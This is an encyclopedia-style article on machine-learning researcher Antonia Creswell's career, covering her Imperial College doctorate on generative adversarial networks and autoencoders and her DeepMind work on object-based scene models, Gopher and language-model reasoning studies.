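# Antonia Creswell: research career from Imperial College London to DeepMind

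## Education, posts and public record

Antonia Creswell is a machine-learning researcher who wrote her doctoral thesis at Imperial College London and then worked at DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London. She first worked on programs that learn to produce images, then on models that treat a scene as a set of separate objects, and from about 2021 on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She has given few interviews, and most of the evidence for her career comes from short author biographies, a library record of her thesis and the author lists of her papers.

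### From bioengineering to deep learning

Creswell's first degree was in biomedical engineering at Imperial, though sources describe it slightly differently. Her biography on Digital Podcast lists a master's degree with an exchange year at the University of California, Davis. Her author biography in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), a survey paper by Creswell, White and colleagues, lists a first-class degree but doesn't mention the year abroad. Creswell told the conference organiser RE·WORK that her first degree was an undergraduate degree in bioengineering. It was probably an integrated master's, a four-year course that many British engineering students enter straight from school, since that would fit all three descriptions.

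The RE·WORK conversation is her fullest account of how she came to the field. It took place at the company's Deep Learning Summit in London, which Digital Watch's *Deep Learning Summit London / Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant Summit London* dates to 21–22 September 2017. By her second year, and perhaps earlier, Creswell had decided that she wanted to work on computer vision, which extracts information from images. In California she could choose many of her modules, and she chose those that would let her do more of it. Her final-year project changed her direction within vision. She said she did it "in the states" but did not make clear whether it was part of her year at Davis.

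For that project she used what she called deep features, which come from neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many units. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Its output becomes one of the inputs to the next layer. The computer sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the output the researcher wants, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many examples. "Deep" learning is the same procedure with many layers.

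Once such a network has learned to name the objects in a large collection of photographs, its early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and its later layers to more complicated patterns. A student with a different and much smaller task can feed new pictures into the trained network and use the numbers from a layer before the last as a description of each picture. These numbers are the deep features. When Creswell tried them, her results improved "overnight", and she concluded that deep learning was the way forward for computer vision. She doesn't give the project's subject or any figures in the interview, so the story explains her choice of career but is weak evidence about the technique.

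Creswell's 2017 author biography gives 2011 in brackets after her degree and 2015 after her doctorate. The second date can't be a graduation year, because the same sentence describes her as a current PhD student, so both are probably starting years. On that reading, her degree ran from 2011 to 2015, the normal length of an integrated master's, and her doctorate followed directly. Her earliest indexed papers, from 2016, fit that sequence. So does her final-year project, which used features from a pre-trained network. This technique became common only after 2012, when a deep network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so a student who graduated in 2011 is unlikely to have used it.

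This is still an inference. Some of her co-authors' biographies in the same paper give the year of completion in the same position, so the position of a year doesn't show whether it marks entry or graduation. A typing error is also possible. She most likely entered in 2011 and graduated in 2015, but neither year is confirmed as her graduation date.

### The doctorate at Imperial

Creswell took her doctorate under Anil Bharath in the Biologically Inspired Computer Vision Group of Imperial College London's bioengineering department. The group's *People* page lists "Dr Antonia Creswell" among its recent PhD alumni. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public body, funded her doctorate. She acknowledges its doctoral training scholarship in the 2017 survey, and the library record of her thesis, *Representation learning using generative models* (2019), also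 names the council. That record gives the only firm date for the end of her time as a student.

Bharath is an electrical engineer. According to Imperial College London's *Professor Anil Bharath* page, he has worked since the mid-1990s on convolution-based methods for visual processing, in which the computer slides small filters across an image. In 2002 he and Maria Petrou started a project to reverse-engineer human vision, which produced a blueprint for part of the brain's visual system. Bharath has a recurring interest in the nature of the representations that deep networks learn, which became the subject of Creswell's thesis.

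A representation is the list of numbers that a model produces from an input. A small colour photograph, 64 pixels by 64, is already a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel, but that list is hard to use. No single number in it shows whether the face in the picture is smiling, and nearly all of them change if the head moves slightly to the left. A good representation is usually much shorter, and a simple rule applied to it can detect the smile. The deep features in Creswell's student project were a representation in this sense. In her thesis summary, she describes the aim as processing images so that later tasks such as classification, retrieval or robotics become easier.

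Her student project used a network that was already trained. Researchers most often train a network from scratch on labelled data, which are examples that a person has marked with the right answer, such as "cat" or "bus" for a picture. Without labels, the training target has to come from the data themselves. For instance, a network can be trained to rebuild a picture from a compressed version of it. Creswell worked mostly without labels, and she told RE·WORK that this suited a PhD project because students often find labelled data hard to get.

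Creswell's chosen tool was the generative model, which learns the pattern of its training data and can produce new examples of it. In the interview, she gave the example of a model that sees a large number of faces and then generates faces of people who do not exist. In statistical terms, the training pictures are samples from a probability distribution that gives a high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like faces and almost none to random speckle. The model learns an approximation to that distribution and draws new samples from it. A model that can produce many convincing faces must somewhere represent how faces differ, and a researcher may be able to reuse that representation for another purpose.

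In 2017 she said the main difficulty at a university was "resource", a word she did not expand on. Another was knowing whether a generative model was any good. A classifier can be scored by the share of its answers that are right, but there is no right answer to a request for a new face. She thought the only good test available was to show the pictures to people, but designing such experiments takes training in human perception that deep-learning researchers do not usually have. She had tried to work with people who had it. Her thesis two years later returned to the problem with a proposal for evaluating generative models without reference to any particular task.

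Digital Podcast's biography also lists three internships, at Twitter (Magic Pony), Cortexica and UNMADE. It gives no dates but describes her as a PhD candidate, so all three came before the end of her doctorate. Magic Pony was a London start-up that used neural networks to sharpen images and video, and Twitter bought it in 2016. UNMADE, also in London, made software for customising clothes. Cortexica had the closest ties to her research. Bharath and Jeffrey Ng had founded it in 2008 to sell visual search, which finds pictures similar to one a customer submits. In the 2017 biography, Creswell gave visual search as one of the two applications of her doctoral work. Biswa Sengupta, Cortexica's chief scientist for a time, was also one of her co-authors.

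### DeepMind

There seems to be no public announcement of when Creswell joined DeepMind, but the change in her co-authors is a rough guide. Her page on RankDBLP, an index of computer-science publications, has 32 entries, often listing a preprint and its published version separately. She is the first author of 21. Bharath is a co-author on every entry from 2016 to 2018, on three of the four from 2019, and on none after that. The fourth is a preprint with Murray Shanahan, Kyriacos Nikiforou, Christos Kaplanis, David Barrett and Marta Garnelo.

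Shanahan's name alone would not prove a move, because he has held both a chair at Imperial and a post at DeepMind. In 2020 Creswell was first author of a preprint with ten co-authors, including Oriol Vinyals, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers. In 2021 she and 79 others co-wrote the report on Gopher, a DeepMind large language model. This is all consistent with a move in 2019, around the time she finished her thesis. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explicitly lists her at Google DeepMind in London. It gives no job titles, so any title for her, including "research scientist", would be a guess.

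Shanahan was her most frequent collaborator in these years, and co-wrote eight of the 15 entries that do not include Bharath. They worked first on networks that represent objects and the relations between them, and then, from 2022, on reasoning with language models. Irina Higgins first appears as a co-author on the Gopher report, but it has 80 authors, so it is weak evidence that she and Creswell worked together closely. The papers of 2022 are better evidence. One, by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins alone, introduces Selection-Inference, a method that splits each step of reasoning into choosing facts and drawing a conclusion from them. Another, whose nine authors include Creswell and Higgins, compares ways of training a model to solve mathematical problems.

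The new subject is closely related to the old one, because a language model is also a generative model, one that produces text instead of pictures. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) describes it as a model of the statistical distribution of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) in a vast body of human writing. Given a piece of text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text so far is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the likely continuation is "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan stresses that the question put to the model is really which words tend to follow these in human writing, not who first walked on the Moon.

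The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the model's response depends a good deal on how it is written. Shanahan gives the example of a nonsense pattern in which "brink, brank" is followed by "brunk", and "spliffy, splaffy" by "spluffy". If the prompt then ends with "crick, crack", the most likely continuation is "cruck". The model continues the pattern without being retrained. Similarly, a prompt that contains a few problems worked out step by step tends to produce an answer that also proceeds in steps. These steps are often valid, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Shanahan cites two of Creswell's papers at this point as work towards reasoning systems that people could trust.

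He also thanks a "Toni Creswell" in the acknowledgements, for "invaluable (and robust) discussions". This is almost certainly Antonia Creswell. The others he thanks include Kaplanis, Nikiforou and Andrew Lampinen, all of whom had written papers with her.

### After 2022

RankDBLP's list ends with a 2023 conference paper by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, the published version of their 2022 preprint. The list omits a July 2024 article by Lampinen and colleagues, the latest work known to carry Creswell's name. That article does not show where she was working in 2024, because it grew out of a 2022 preprint by the same authors, with one exception, and journal affiliations often record where an author did the work rather than where the author moved later. The experiments on human volunteers date from 2023, but any of the eight authors could have run them.

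There is no public report of a later post under either "Antonia" or "Toni" Creswell. Bharath's laboratory page lists her without a current employer. The indexes may have missed later papers, and many researchers in industry publish little for years at a time, so the lack of later records is not evidence that she left DeepMind or that she stayed.

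## Doctoral research on generative models of images

Creswell's doctoral research built on the generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique in which two neural networks train against each other. She first used it to make a collection of drawings searchable, and later adapted adversarial training to control what information a representation contains.

### How a GAN learns

In their 2017 survey, Creswell and colleagues compare the two networks to an art forger and an art expert. The forger is the generator, which turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. The expert is the discriminator, which receives both real pictures and forgeries and estimates the probability that each is real. The generator has no direct access to real pictures and learns only through the discriminator. The computer works backwards through the discriminator to find how each pixel of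 a forgery should change to look more genuine, then adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and defined a single score for the contest:

V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

D(x) is the discriminator's output for a real picture x, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from the latent vector z, and E is an average over many samples. V is high when real pictures score near 1 and generated ones near 0, so the discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues write the problem as min over G, max over D, which means finding the best discriminator for each generator, then choosing the generator whose best discriminator does worst. The survey prints the reverse order, probably by mistake, because the analysis around it follows Goodfellow's.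 Taken literally, the reversed order has the generator respond to a fixed discriminator, and its best response would be to make only copies of whichever picture that discriminator scores highest.

The best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of a picture x in the real data and p_g(x) its density among the forgeries. That picture contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

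D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose there are two possible pictures, A and B. A makes up 60% of the real data and 20% of the forgeries, so its D* is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. B makes up 40% of the real data and 80% of the forgeries, so its D* is 0.4/1.2, or one third. With natural logarithms, V is about −1.214. If the generator learns to produce A 60% of the time, the densities match, D* is 0.5 for both pictures, and V = log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −log 4 ≈ −1.386.

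Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can reduce the best discriminator's score below this value, and that only a generator that matches the real data exactly can reach it. They did this by rewriting V, for the discriminator D*, as −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before every change to the generator. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two networks. Early in training, the generator's images are obviously fake and D(G(z)) is close to 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives the generator little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same ideal solution but a much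 steeper slope at the start.

### The survey and its open problems

Creswell and colleagues published the survey in *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine* in January 2018, after the 2017 preprint. They wrote for engineers who already knew Fourier transforms and principal component analysis (PCA), which describe a signal as a weighted sum of simpler patterns. The latent vector in a GAN corresponds to the weights. PCA maps the weights to the signal linearly, while a generator uses many non-linear layers and can describe far more complicated data. Creswell and her colleagues also pointed out that either of the GAN's two networks can supply a representation for other tasks, which was her main interest.

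Much of the survey is about problems with GANs. In mode collapse, the generator produces nearly the same picture whatever latent vector it receives. Training is also unstable, partly because the solution is a saddle point, a minimum for one network and a maximum for the other, while standard training methods are designed to find minima. The survey also relays an argument by Arjovsky and Bottou that real photographs and generated images each occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. If the two regions don't overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly, and the generator then gets no useful signal about how to improve. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) replaces V with a different measure of distance that is more likely to provide a useful signal. The survey left the problem of how to evaluate the results largely open, since different measures can rank the same models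 differently.

According to *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), diffusion models have replaced GANs as the main tools for image generation. These models remove noise from a picture over many steps, and researchers commonly convert them into faster, one-step GANs. *ROAD* (2026) extends purely adversarial training of one-step generators to large-scale text-to-image models.

### Sketch-GAN

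In her thesis, Creswell proposes four models for learning representations. The earliest, Sketch-GAN, addressed a problem at the UK's National Archives, which wanted researchers to be able to search for a merchant mark by showing the computer a similar one. Merchant marks are line symbols that identified a merchant's property. They appear on some of the more than 70,000 documents the archive had collected from the Prize Papers, records from the 16th to 19th centuries that helped establish whether a ship had been legitimately captured at sea.

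Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Adversarial Training For Sketch Retrieval*, cut out 2,000 marks by hand from 76 photographs of pages. The marks had no labels, and for many it wasn't clear what the label would be. Creswell and Bharath trained a GAN on the marks, then kept only the discriminator, without its last layer, which classifies marks as real or fake. The remaining layers turn any mark into a list of 1,024 numbers. To compare two marks, the computer scales each list to unit length, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. A search returns the marks with the highest totals.

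Networks for photographs usually have small filters, often 3 pixels by 3, which pick up fine detail. Merchant marks have no texture or colour, so Sketch-GAN has 9-by-9 filters in the discriminator's first layer and 5-by-5 filters after that. When Creswell and Bharath rotated, shifted or resized a mark, Sketch-GAN's representation generally changed less than that of a smaller version of a standard GAN. This stability alone is weak evidence that the representation is useful, because a network that represented every mark with the same numbers would also be stable.

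The searches are better evidence, because Sketch-GAN found an exact match for five of the 15 published queries and the standard design missed three of those five. But Creswell and Bharath judged the results by eye, took the queries from the training marks and gave no overall retrieval score. Neither network converged, so they stopped training after a fixed 2,000 iterations. The work is a promising demonstration on a small and awkward collection. *Deep Learning for Free-Hand Sketch* (2020), a survey of sketch research, cites it as a method for searching sketches without class labels.

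### Denoising adversarial autoencoders

Her next two models were autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that code.

Researchers already had two ways to improve the codes. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives a corrupted picture and the decoder reconstructs the clean one, so the code must capture structure that remains after the corruption. The adversarial autoencoder of Makhzani and colleagues applies the adversarial training of a GAN to codes instead of pictures. A discriminator learns to distinguish the codes from random samples of a chosen distribution, the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The decoder can then turn a new sample from the prior into a new picture.

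Creswell and Bharath (2017), in *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoders*, combined the two. Let x be a clean picture, x̃ the same picture with random noise added, E the encoder, R the decoder and d the discriminator. Training reduces two quantities:

L_rec = cross-entropy between x and R(E(x̃)), pixel by pixel

L_prior = average of log(1 − d(E(x̃)))

L_rec falls as the reconstructed image gets closer to the clean one, and L_prior falls as the discriminator misclassifies codes as samples from the prior. The adversarial training now uses codes of about 200 numbers instead of images with thousands of pixels, which is why the 2017 survey lists adversarial autoencoders among the easier models to train.

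Adding noise makes it harder to generate new pictures. L_prior shapes the codes of noisy pictures, and Creswell and Bharath found that decoding a draw from the prior then gave poor results. For the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), they instead started with a random code and repeatedly decoded it, added noise to the result and encoded it again. They proved that, under idealised conditions, this process converges to the distribution of codes that the decoder needs. The integrating version (iDAAE) avoids this repetition. During training, it makes several noisy copies of each picture, usually five, and gives the discriminator the average of their codes. A single draw from the prior is then enough to generate a picture.

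They tested the models mainly on Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 writing systems; Sprites, a set of small cartoon figures; and CelebA, about 250,000 photographs of celebrities. The clearest gain was on Omniglot, where a separate classifier identified 964 characters from their codes after being trained on 19 examples of each. Its accuracy was 34.02% with iDAAE codes and 31.74% with DAAE codes, compared with 18.36% for an adversarial autoencoder without noise.

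However, PCA scored 31.02% on the same test, so the DAAE recognised only seven more of the 964 characters than a much older linear method. The noise clearly helped the adversarial autoencoder, but this result is weak evidence that the task needed a deep network. In a smaller test with 20 characters absent from the autoencoders' training data, the DAAE had a larger lead over PCA, scoring 83% against 76.75%, while the iDAAE scored slightly lower than the version without noise.

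In her thesis, Creswell emphasises that the codes have a "near-linear structure", so that a simple linear classifier can read attributes such as blond hair from them. The CelebA results support this. On nine of 12 attributes, the adversarial autoencoders beat published results for variational autoencoders, which push codes towards the prior with a formula instead of a discriminator. But the version without noise also did well, so the gains probably come mostly from the adversarial training that Makhzani and colleagues had introduced.

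### Separating a face from its smile

The last model in the thesis uses some labelled data. In *Adversarial Information Factorization*, Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) aimed to change one attribute of a face, such as a smile, while keeping the person recognisable. Their encoder produces a list of numbers for the person's identity and one extra number for the attribute. To remove a smile, the user encodes the photograph, changes the extra number from 1 to 0 and decodes the result.

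In a simpler design, the switch may do nothing, because training rewards an accurate copy of the original face and the encoder can store the smile in the identity numbers along with everything else. The decoder can then reproduce the smile without using the switch.

Creswell and colleagues added an auxiliary network trained to predict the attribute from the identity numbers alone. They trained the encoder to make this network fail, which removes information about the smile from the identity numbers. The decoder still needs that information to rebuild the face, so it has to get it from the switch. The model also includes a GAN discriminator, but only to make the pictures sharper.

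Creswell and colleagues tested the model by editing smiling faces from CelebA. An independent classifier classified 98% of the edited faces as not smiling, compared with 22% for an earlier model by Bao and colleagues. Both models reconstructed faces with the same average error, 0.011. When Creswell and colleagues removed the auxiliary network's contribution from their model, the success rate fell to 28%. This result is a better comparison than the one with Bao's model, because that model was designed to generate faces of a chosen person, not to edit a single attribute.

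The term "identity" is too narrow for the rest of the code, which also has to describe the lighting, the background and the angle of the head. The paper measures how closely the model copies a face, but does not test whether people, or a face-recognition system, would take the edited face for the same person. The evidence that the model can change the smile is therefore much stronger than the evidence that nothing else changes.

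### Inverting a generator

Creswell also worked on a limitation of GANs. A generator turns a latent vector into an image, but an ordinary GAN has no way to recover the latent vector from an image. Without that vector, researchers cannot use the latent space to edit or classify an existing photograph.

Other researchers had trained an additional network to make the reverse journey. Creswell and Bharath (2016), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, used a search instead. It starts with a random latent vector z, generates a picture and compares it with the target x. The error is

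L(z) = −[x log G(z) + (1 − x) log(1 − G(z))]

taken over all the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. The error for each pixel is smallest when G(z) equals x. The computer finds the direction in which L falls fastest, moves z a small step that way and repeats the process. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, except that the generator's weights stay fixed and only its input changes. The method works on any GAN that is already trained, provided the user has access to the generator's internal computations, and it can process many pictures in parallel.

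Creswell and Bharath first tested inversion on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Omniglot. On MNIST, the average pixel error was 0.027, and the reconstructed digits generally kept their handwriting style as well as their identity. Keeping z within the range of values used in training raised the error to 0.032, so the search seemed to work without that restriction. On Omniglot, they trained the generator on 30 writing systems and inverted characters from the other 20. Most of the reconstructions were sharp, but one failed badly.

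The search needs many passes through the generator for each picture or batch, whereas a trained encoder needs only one pass. It can also settle on a latent vector that is better than its neighbours but far from the best available, in which case the search rather than the generator causes the bad copy.

### Judging generated images

In 2017 Creswell complained to RE·WORK that only human viewers could judge generated images well, and her own experiments had this problem. She and Bharath evaluated the DAAE by estimating how probable real Omniglot characters were under the model, a common measure of quality. Extra rounds of decoding and encoding improved the score on characters the model had trained on but worsened it on new ones, so the measure could not show whether the extra rounds helped.

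A researcher can instead score a model by its usefulness for a task, such as classification. But a classifier can separate cars from trucks without using colour, so it may score well even if the representation has lost colour information. Creswell's thesis summary does not name her task-independent evaluation method, but the method is probably inversion, which Creswell and Bharath had already developed into a way to compare GANs in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2018).

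Creswell and Bharath reasoned that a generator that has learned the full range of faces should be able to closely reproduce a face that was not in its training data. They therefore inverted pictures held back from training and measured the average squared error of the copies. They also added a small penalty for improbable latent vectors. On CelebA, the error was 0.118 for a standard GAN, 0.109 for one trained with added noise and 0.042 for a WGAN. This order agreed with earlier findings about the three methods, and they took that agreement as support for the measure.

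The copies also revealed specific gaps. None of the three models could reproduce a face in profile, and a generator trained on shoes left the laces off a red pair. Such gaps can be easy to miss in a page of random samples, because the samples contain only what the generator can make.

The measure is less informative about the quality of new pictures. A generator might copy every test face and still produce nonsense from most random latent vectors. Squared error is also a poor guide to human perception, since a slight shift in position can increase it more than a blur that any viewer would notice. The CelebA figures come from only 100 test faces, too few to separate models with similar scores, although the WGAN's lead is large. Inversion let Creswell find what a generator had failed to learn, but people still had to judge whether its pictures looked real.

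## Objects, relations and tests of language models

Creswell's doctoral models turned a whole picture into one list of numbers. Most of her DeepMind papers from 2019 to 2021 concern object-based models, which give each object in a scene its own list. She led two of these projects, AlignNet and a model that predicts future frames, and co-authored two others. She also co-authored the language-model papers described below, but did not lead any of them.

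An object-based model has to keep track of which object is which. If a program stores a red ball in slot 1 and a blue ball in slot 2, then swaps them in the next frame, both balls will seem to have changed colour when it compares the frames slot by slot. This also harms training, because a perfect prediction of the next frame will look wrong if its objects are in a different order. The problem is harder when an object disappears behind a pillar for a few frames.

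### PrediNet

The earliest of the four projects avoided this problem by using single images. *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PrediNet, a network whose output can be read as a set of logical statements about pairs of objects. Creswell was the third of six authors.

PrediNet starts with a list of features for each patch of an image, including the patch's position. It has 32 parallel units, called heads, and each picks out two things to compare. To pick one, a head gives every patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patches' features. If nearly all the weight falls on one patch, the average describes whatever is there. Call the two averages E₁ and E₂. The head then computes

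D = E₁W − E₂W

W is a table of learned weights, shared by all the heads, used to score each object on 16 scales. D is therefore a list of 16 differences, and the head outputs it together with the two positions. If one scale measured redness and the objects scored 0.9 and 0.2, their difference on that scale would be 0.7. Two identical objects would differ by zero on any scale that doesn't depend on position, whatever their shape. This probably helps the network to recognise that two shapes are the same even when the shape is new to it.

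Shanahan and colleagues tested PrediNet on the Relations Game, a set of puzzles they built from coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. In a typical puzzle, the network has to decide whether the shape in the top row also appears in the bottom row. They trained PrediNet on shapes made of five squares, then tested it on shapes made of six squares and on striped squares. In the hardest version of that puzzle, the other two shapes in the bottom row also have to differ from each other. PrediNet got 95.5% of the striped examples right, compared with 80.8% for the best of four other networks. On some easier puzzles, the gap was less than one percentage point.

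They also tested whether the representations could be reused. After training PrediNet on patterns in columns, they froze everything except a small output network, which they retrained on patterns in rows. PrediNet reached 85%, while all four alternatives stayed at chance. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than the original task. In another such comparison, though, it beat only two of the four.

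The logical reading is less impressive in practice. Shanahan and colleagues converted the output into Prolog, a logic programming language, and ran queries on it, but they did not intuitively understand the relations the network had learned. Some heads also focused on corners or halves of objects. "Object" in this paper means whatever a head attends to, which a person may not call an object.

### Matching objects across frames

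Creswell then led work on matching objects between frames. *AlignNet* (Creswell, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2020) uses objects found by MONet, an earlier DeepMind model that splits an image into objects and stores a representation of each in a slot. MONet processes every frame separately, so the same object can be in a different slot each time.

The standard tool for matching two sets is the Hungarian algorithm. Given a mismatch score for every possible pairing, it finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total score. A natural score is the squared difference between two objects' representations, but this can fail when similar objects cross. For example, two identical balls at positions 4 and 6 on a line move towards each other at three units per frame and pass through, so in the next frame they are at 7 and 3. Matching by distance pairs 4 with 3 and 6 with 7, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2.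 The correct matching totals 9 + 9 = 18, so the algorithm swaps the balls.

AlignNet predicts the movement first. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, estimates how each object's representation will change. In the example, it should predict positions 7 and 3, and the correct matching then costs nothing. A second network compares the predictions with the objects in the new frame and produces a matching table, P, which puts the new objects in the old order. Training reduces

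loss = ‖X + Δ − P·X′‖² + 0.1 × H(P)

X holds the objects in the last frame, already in order, Δ holds the predicted changes, and X′ holds the new objects in arbitrary order. The first term measures the difference between the predicted objects and the reordered ones. H(P), the entropy of the table P, is high when P blends several objects instead of choosing one. Without the entropy term, accuracy rose and then fell as the network learned to reduce its error by blending. The network that predicts Δ does not receive the new frame as input. If it did, it might leave the objects in the wrong order and attribute every difference to movement.

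Each accuracy below is the share of objects that a method matched correctly. The first three tests use flat shapes in an environment called SpriteWorld, and the other two use simulated 3D scenes.

| Test | AlignNet | Hungarian algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Up to seven moving shapes | 100% | 99.7% |
| Two shapes, often identical, that usually collide | 100% | 96.4% |
| Up to seven identical shapes | 99.8% | 97.4% |
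| A ball that often rolls behind pillars | 100% | 98.9% |
| An agent moving around a room | 86.2% | 85.8% |

AlignNet's lead is largest where shapes are identical, as expected from the argument about movement. It has almost no lead in the room, because it was designed for scenes where every object stays in view.

Creswell and colleagues therefore built a second version with a memory. Each memory slot accumulates the history of one object, and the network matches new objects to the memory instead of the previous frame. An object that disappears keeps its slot, so the network can match it again when it reappears. They tested this version on an agent that turns away from part of a room and back again, and on scenes in which objects roll, drop and fall into containers. It scored 90% on one test and 96% on the other, compared with 62% and 81% for the Hungarian algorithm. The paper's text and table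 differ on which pair of scores belongs to which test, but the lead is large in both.

AlignNet learns to match objects without labels, but these experiments tested only the matching. They used the simulator's own outlines to separate the objects, so AlignNet was not tested on badly divided scenes. The paper is a technical report that the team had not submitted to a journal or conference.

### Predicting the next frames

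In the next paper, *Unsupervised Object-Based Transition Models for 3D Partially Observable Environments* (2021), Creswell, Kabra and colleagues trained the whole process together, from raw images to predictions, without supplying object outlines. A transition model predicts what an agent will see next from what it has seen and what it does. Such a model could let an agent try out actions in simulation before taking them.

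Their model, Objects-Align-Transition (OAT), has three parts. MONet divides each frame into ten slots. The memory version of AlignNet then assigns their contents to 12 memory slots, so that each object stays in the same slot. Finally, a transition network uses the aligned objects and the agent's action to predict how each representation will change. It can account for interactions between objects, then updates each slot using that slot's own history. OAT processes four observed frames this way, then receives only the agent's actions and uses each prediction as its next input. Because the network predicts changes to existing slots, the predicted objects stay in the same order.

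Most earlier models measured their errors in pixels. The background fills most of the image in a typical room, so a model can score well while getting a small toy completely wrong. OAT compares predicted and observed objects directly. Creswell and colleagues found that models trained with an alternative method, in which the Hungarian algorithm pairs each prediction with a target, did badly when they had to predict further ahead than in training.

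The main test used 100,000 recorded sequences from Playroom, a simulated 3D environment with 10 to 45 objects in each room. The team compared OAT mainly with OP3, which they considered the best existing model of this type. They trained each model to predict six frames ahead and then ran it for 15 frames. OAT's predictions were significantly better than those of OP3 and a version of OAT without alignment.

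By removing parts of the design, the team found that OAT's success depended on combining alignment with errors measured on objects instead of pixels. The team also applied OAT to recordings of a real robot arm and reported accurate predictions over much longer periods than those used in training. Neither experiment tested whether the model would help an agent act better, which the team presented as a possible use for later work.

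That same year, Creswell was fifth of eight authors on *SIMONe* (Kabra, Zoran and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a related model. The model is a form of autoencoder that learns one representation for each object across a whole video and another for each frame, which captures the camera's position. On Playroom videos, it scored 0.80 on the adjusted Rand index for separating and tracking objects, compared with 0.44 for the best of three earlier models. A perfect division scores 1 on this index, and a random one scores about 0.

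### Gopher

By the end of 2021 Creswell was also working on language models. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The paper has 80 authors, but its list of contributions credits Creswell and Irina Higgins with the work on BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests that supplied 62 of the 152 tasks in the evaluation. The two had therefore worked together directly before their 2022 papers on reasoning.

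Most of the tasks were multiple choice. The researchers gave the model a question, measured the probability it assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. Gopher beat the best published result from earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that had one. On a set of exams in 57 subjects it averaged 60%, compared with 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

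Rae and colleagues also trained smaller models on the same data, which let them isolate the effect of size. Size helped most with knowledge and much less with mathematics and logic. On a few tasks, including abstract algebra, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. The researchers thought size alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough on some kinds of reasoning. Creswell's Selection-Inference, which she tested on models from the Gopher family, was one attempt to improve reasoning by other means.

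### Explanations and believable conclusions

In 2022 Creswell joined two team studies of how a prompt's content affects a model's answers. For *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, the researchers used prompts that gave a few solved examples before the real question, and added explanations to those examples. For instance, a prompt might state that 51 is not a prime number and explain that it is 3 times 17. According to RankDBLP, Creswell was the sixth of nine authors, and the study appeared in the findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

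The other study tested whether models share a well-known human weakness. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

> All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

The argument is invalid, because the readers who are professors may not include any students. Most people see this quickly. They are much more likely to accept the same argument if "are professors" becomes "also write essays", because the conclusion is then believable. In one earlier experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

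The team wrote three kinds of new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave them to people and models. The first required simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. The second involved judging whether arguments like the one above were valid. The third was the Wason selection task, in which a person sees four cards and chooses which to turn over to test a rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, the right cards are "beer" and "16". People find this much easier than the same puzzle with arbitrary letters and numbers.

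A revised version from July 2024 reports results for five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the simple inferences, people and models were usually right, and believability made no significant difference to their accuracy. On the arguments, people and every model were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. On the card task, realistic rules significantly helped people and three of the models, with weaker evidence for the other two. Larger models were generally more accurate but not consistently less biased. Worked examples in the prompt reduced errors but did not remove the effect of believability.

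The similarity extends beyond average scores, as models were also less confident on the inferences and arguments that people took longer to answer. But this does not show that people and models reason in the same way. On the card task, people tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, while models made that mistake less often and others more often. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the effect may arise because models copy human errors from their training text, or because they learn to rely on content when most of the text they have to predict is believable. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because doing so would require changing the training data.

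Creswell was the fifth of eight authors. The revised version describes her work as "performed at" Google DeepMind but lists most of the others there without that qualification. This is the best public evidence that she had left the company by July 2024.

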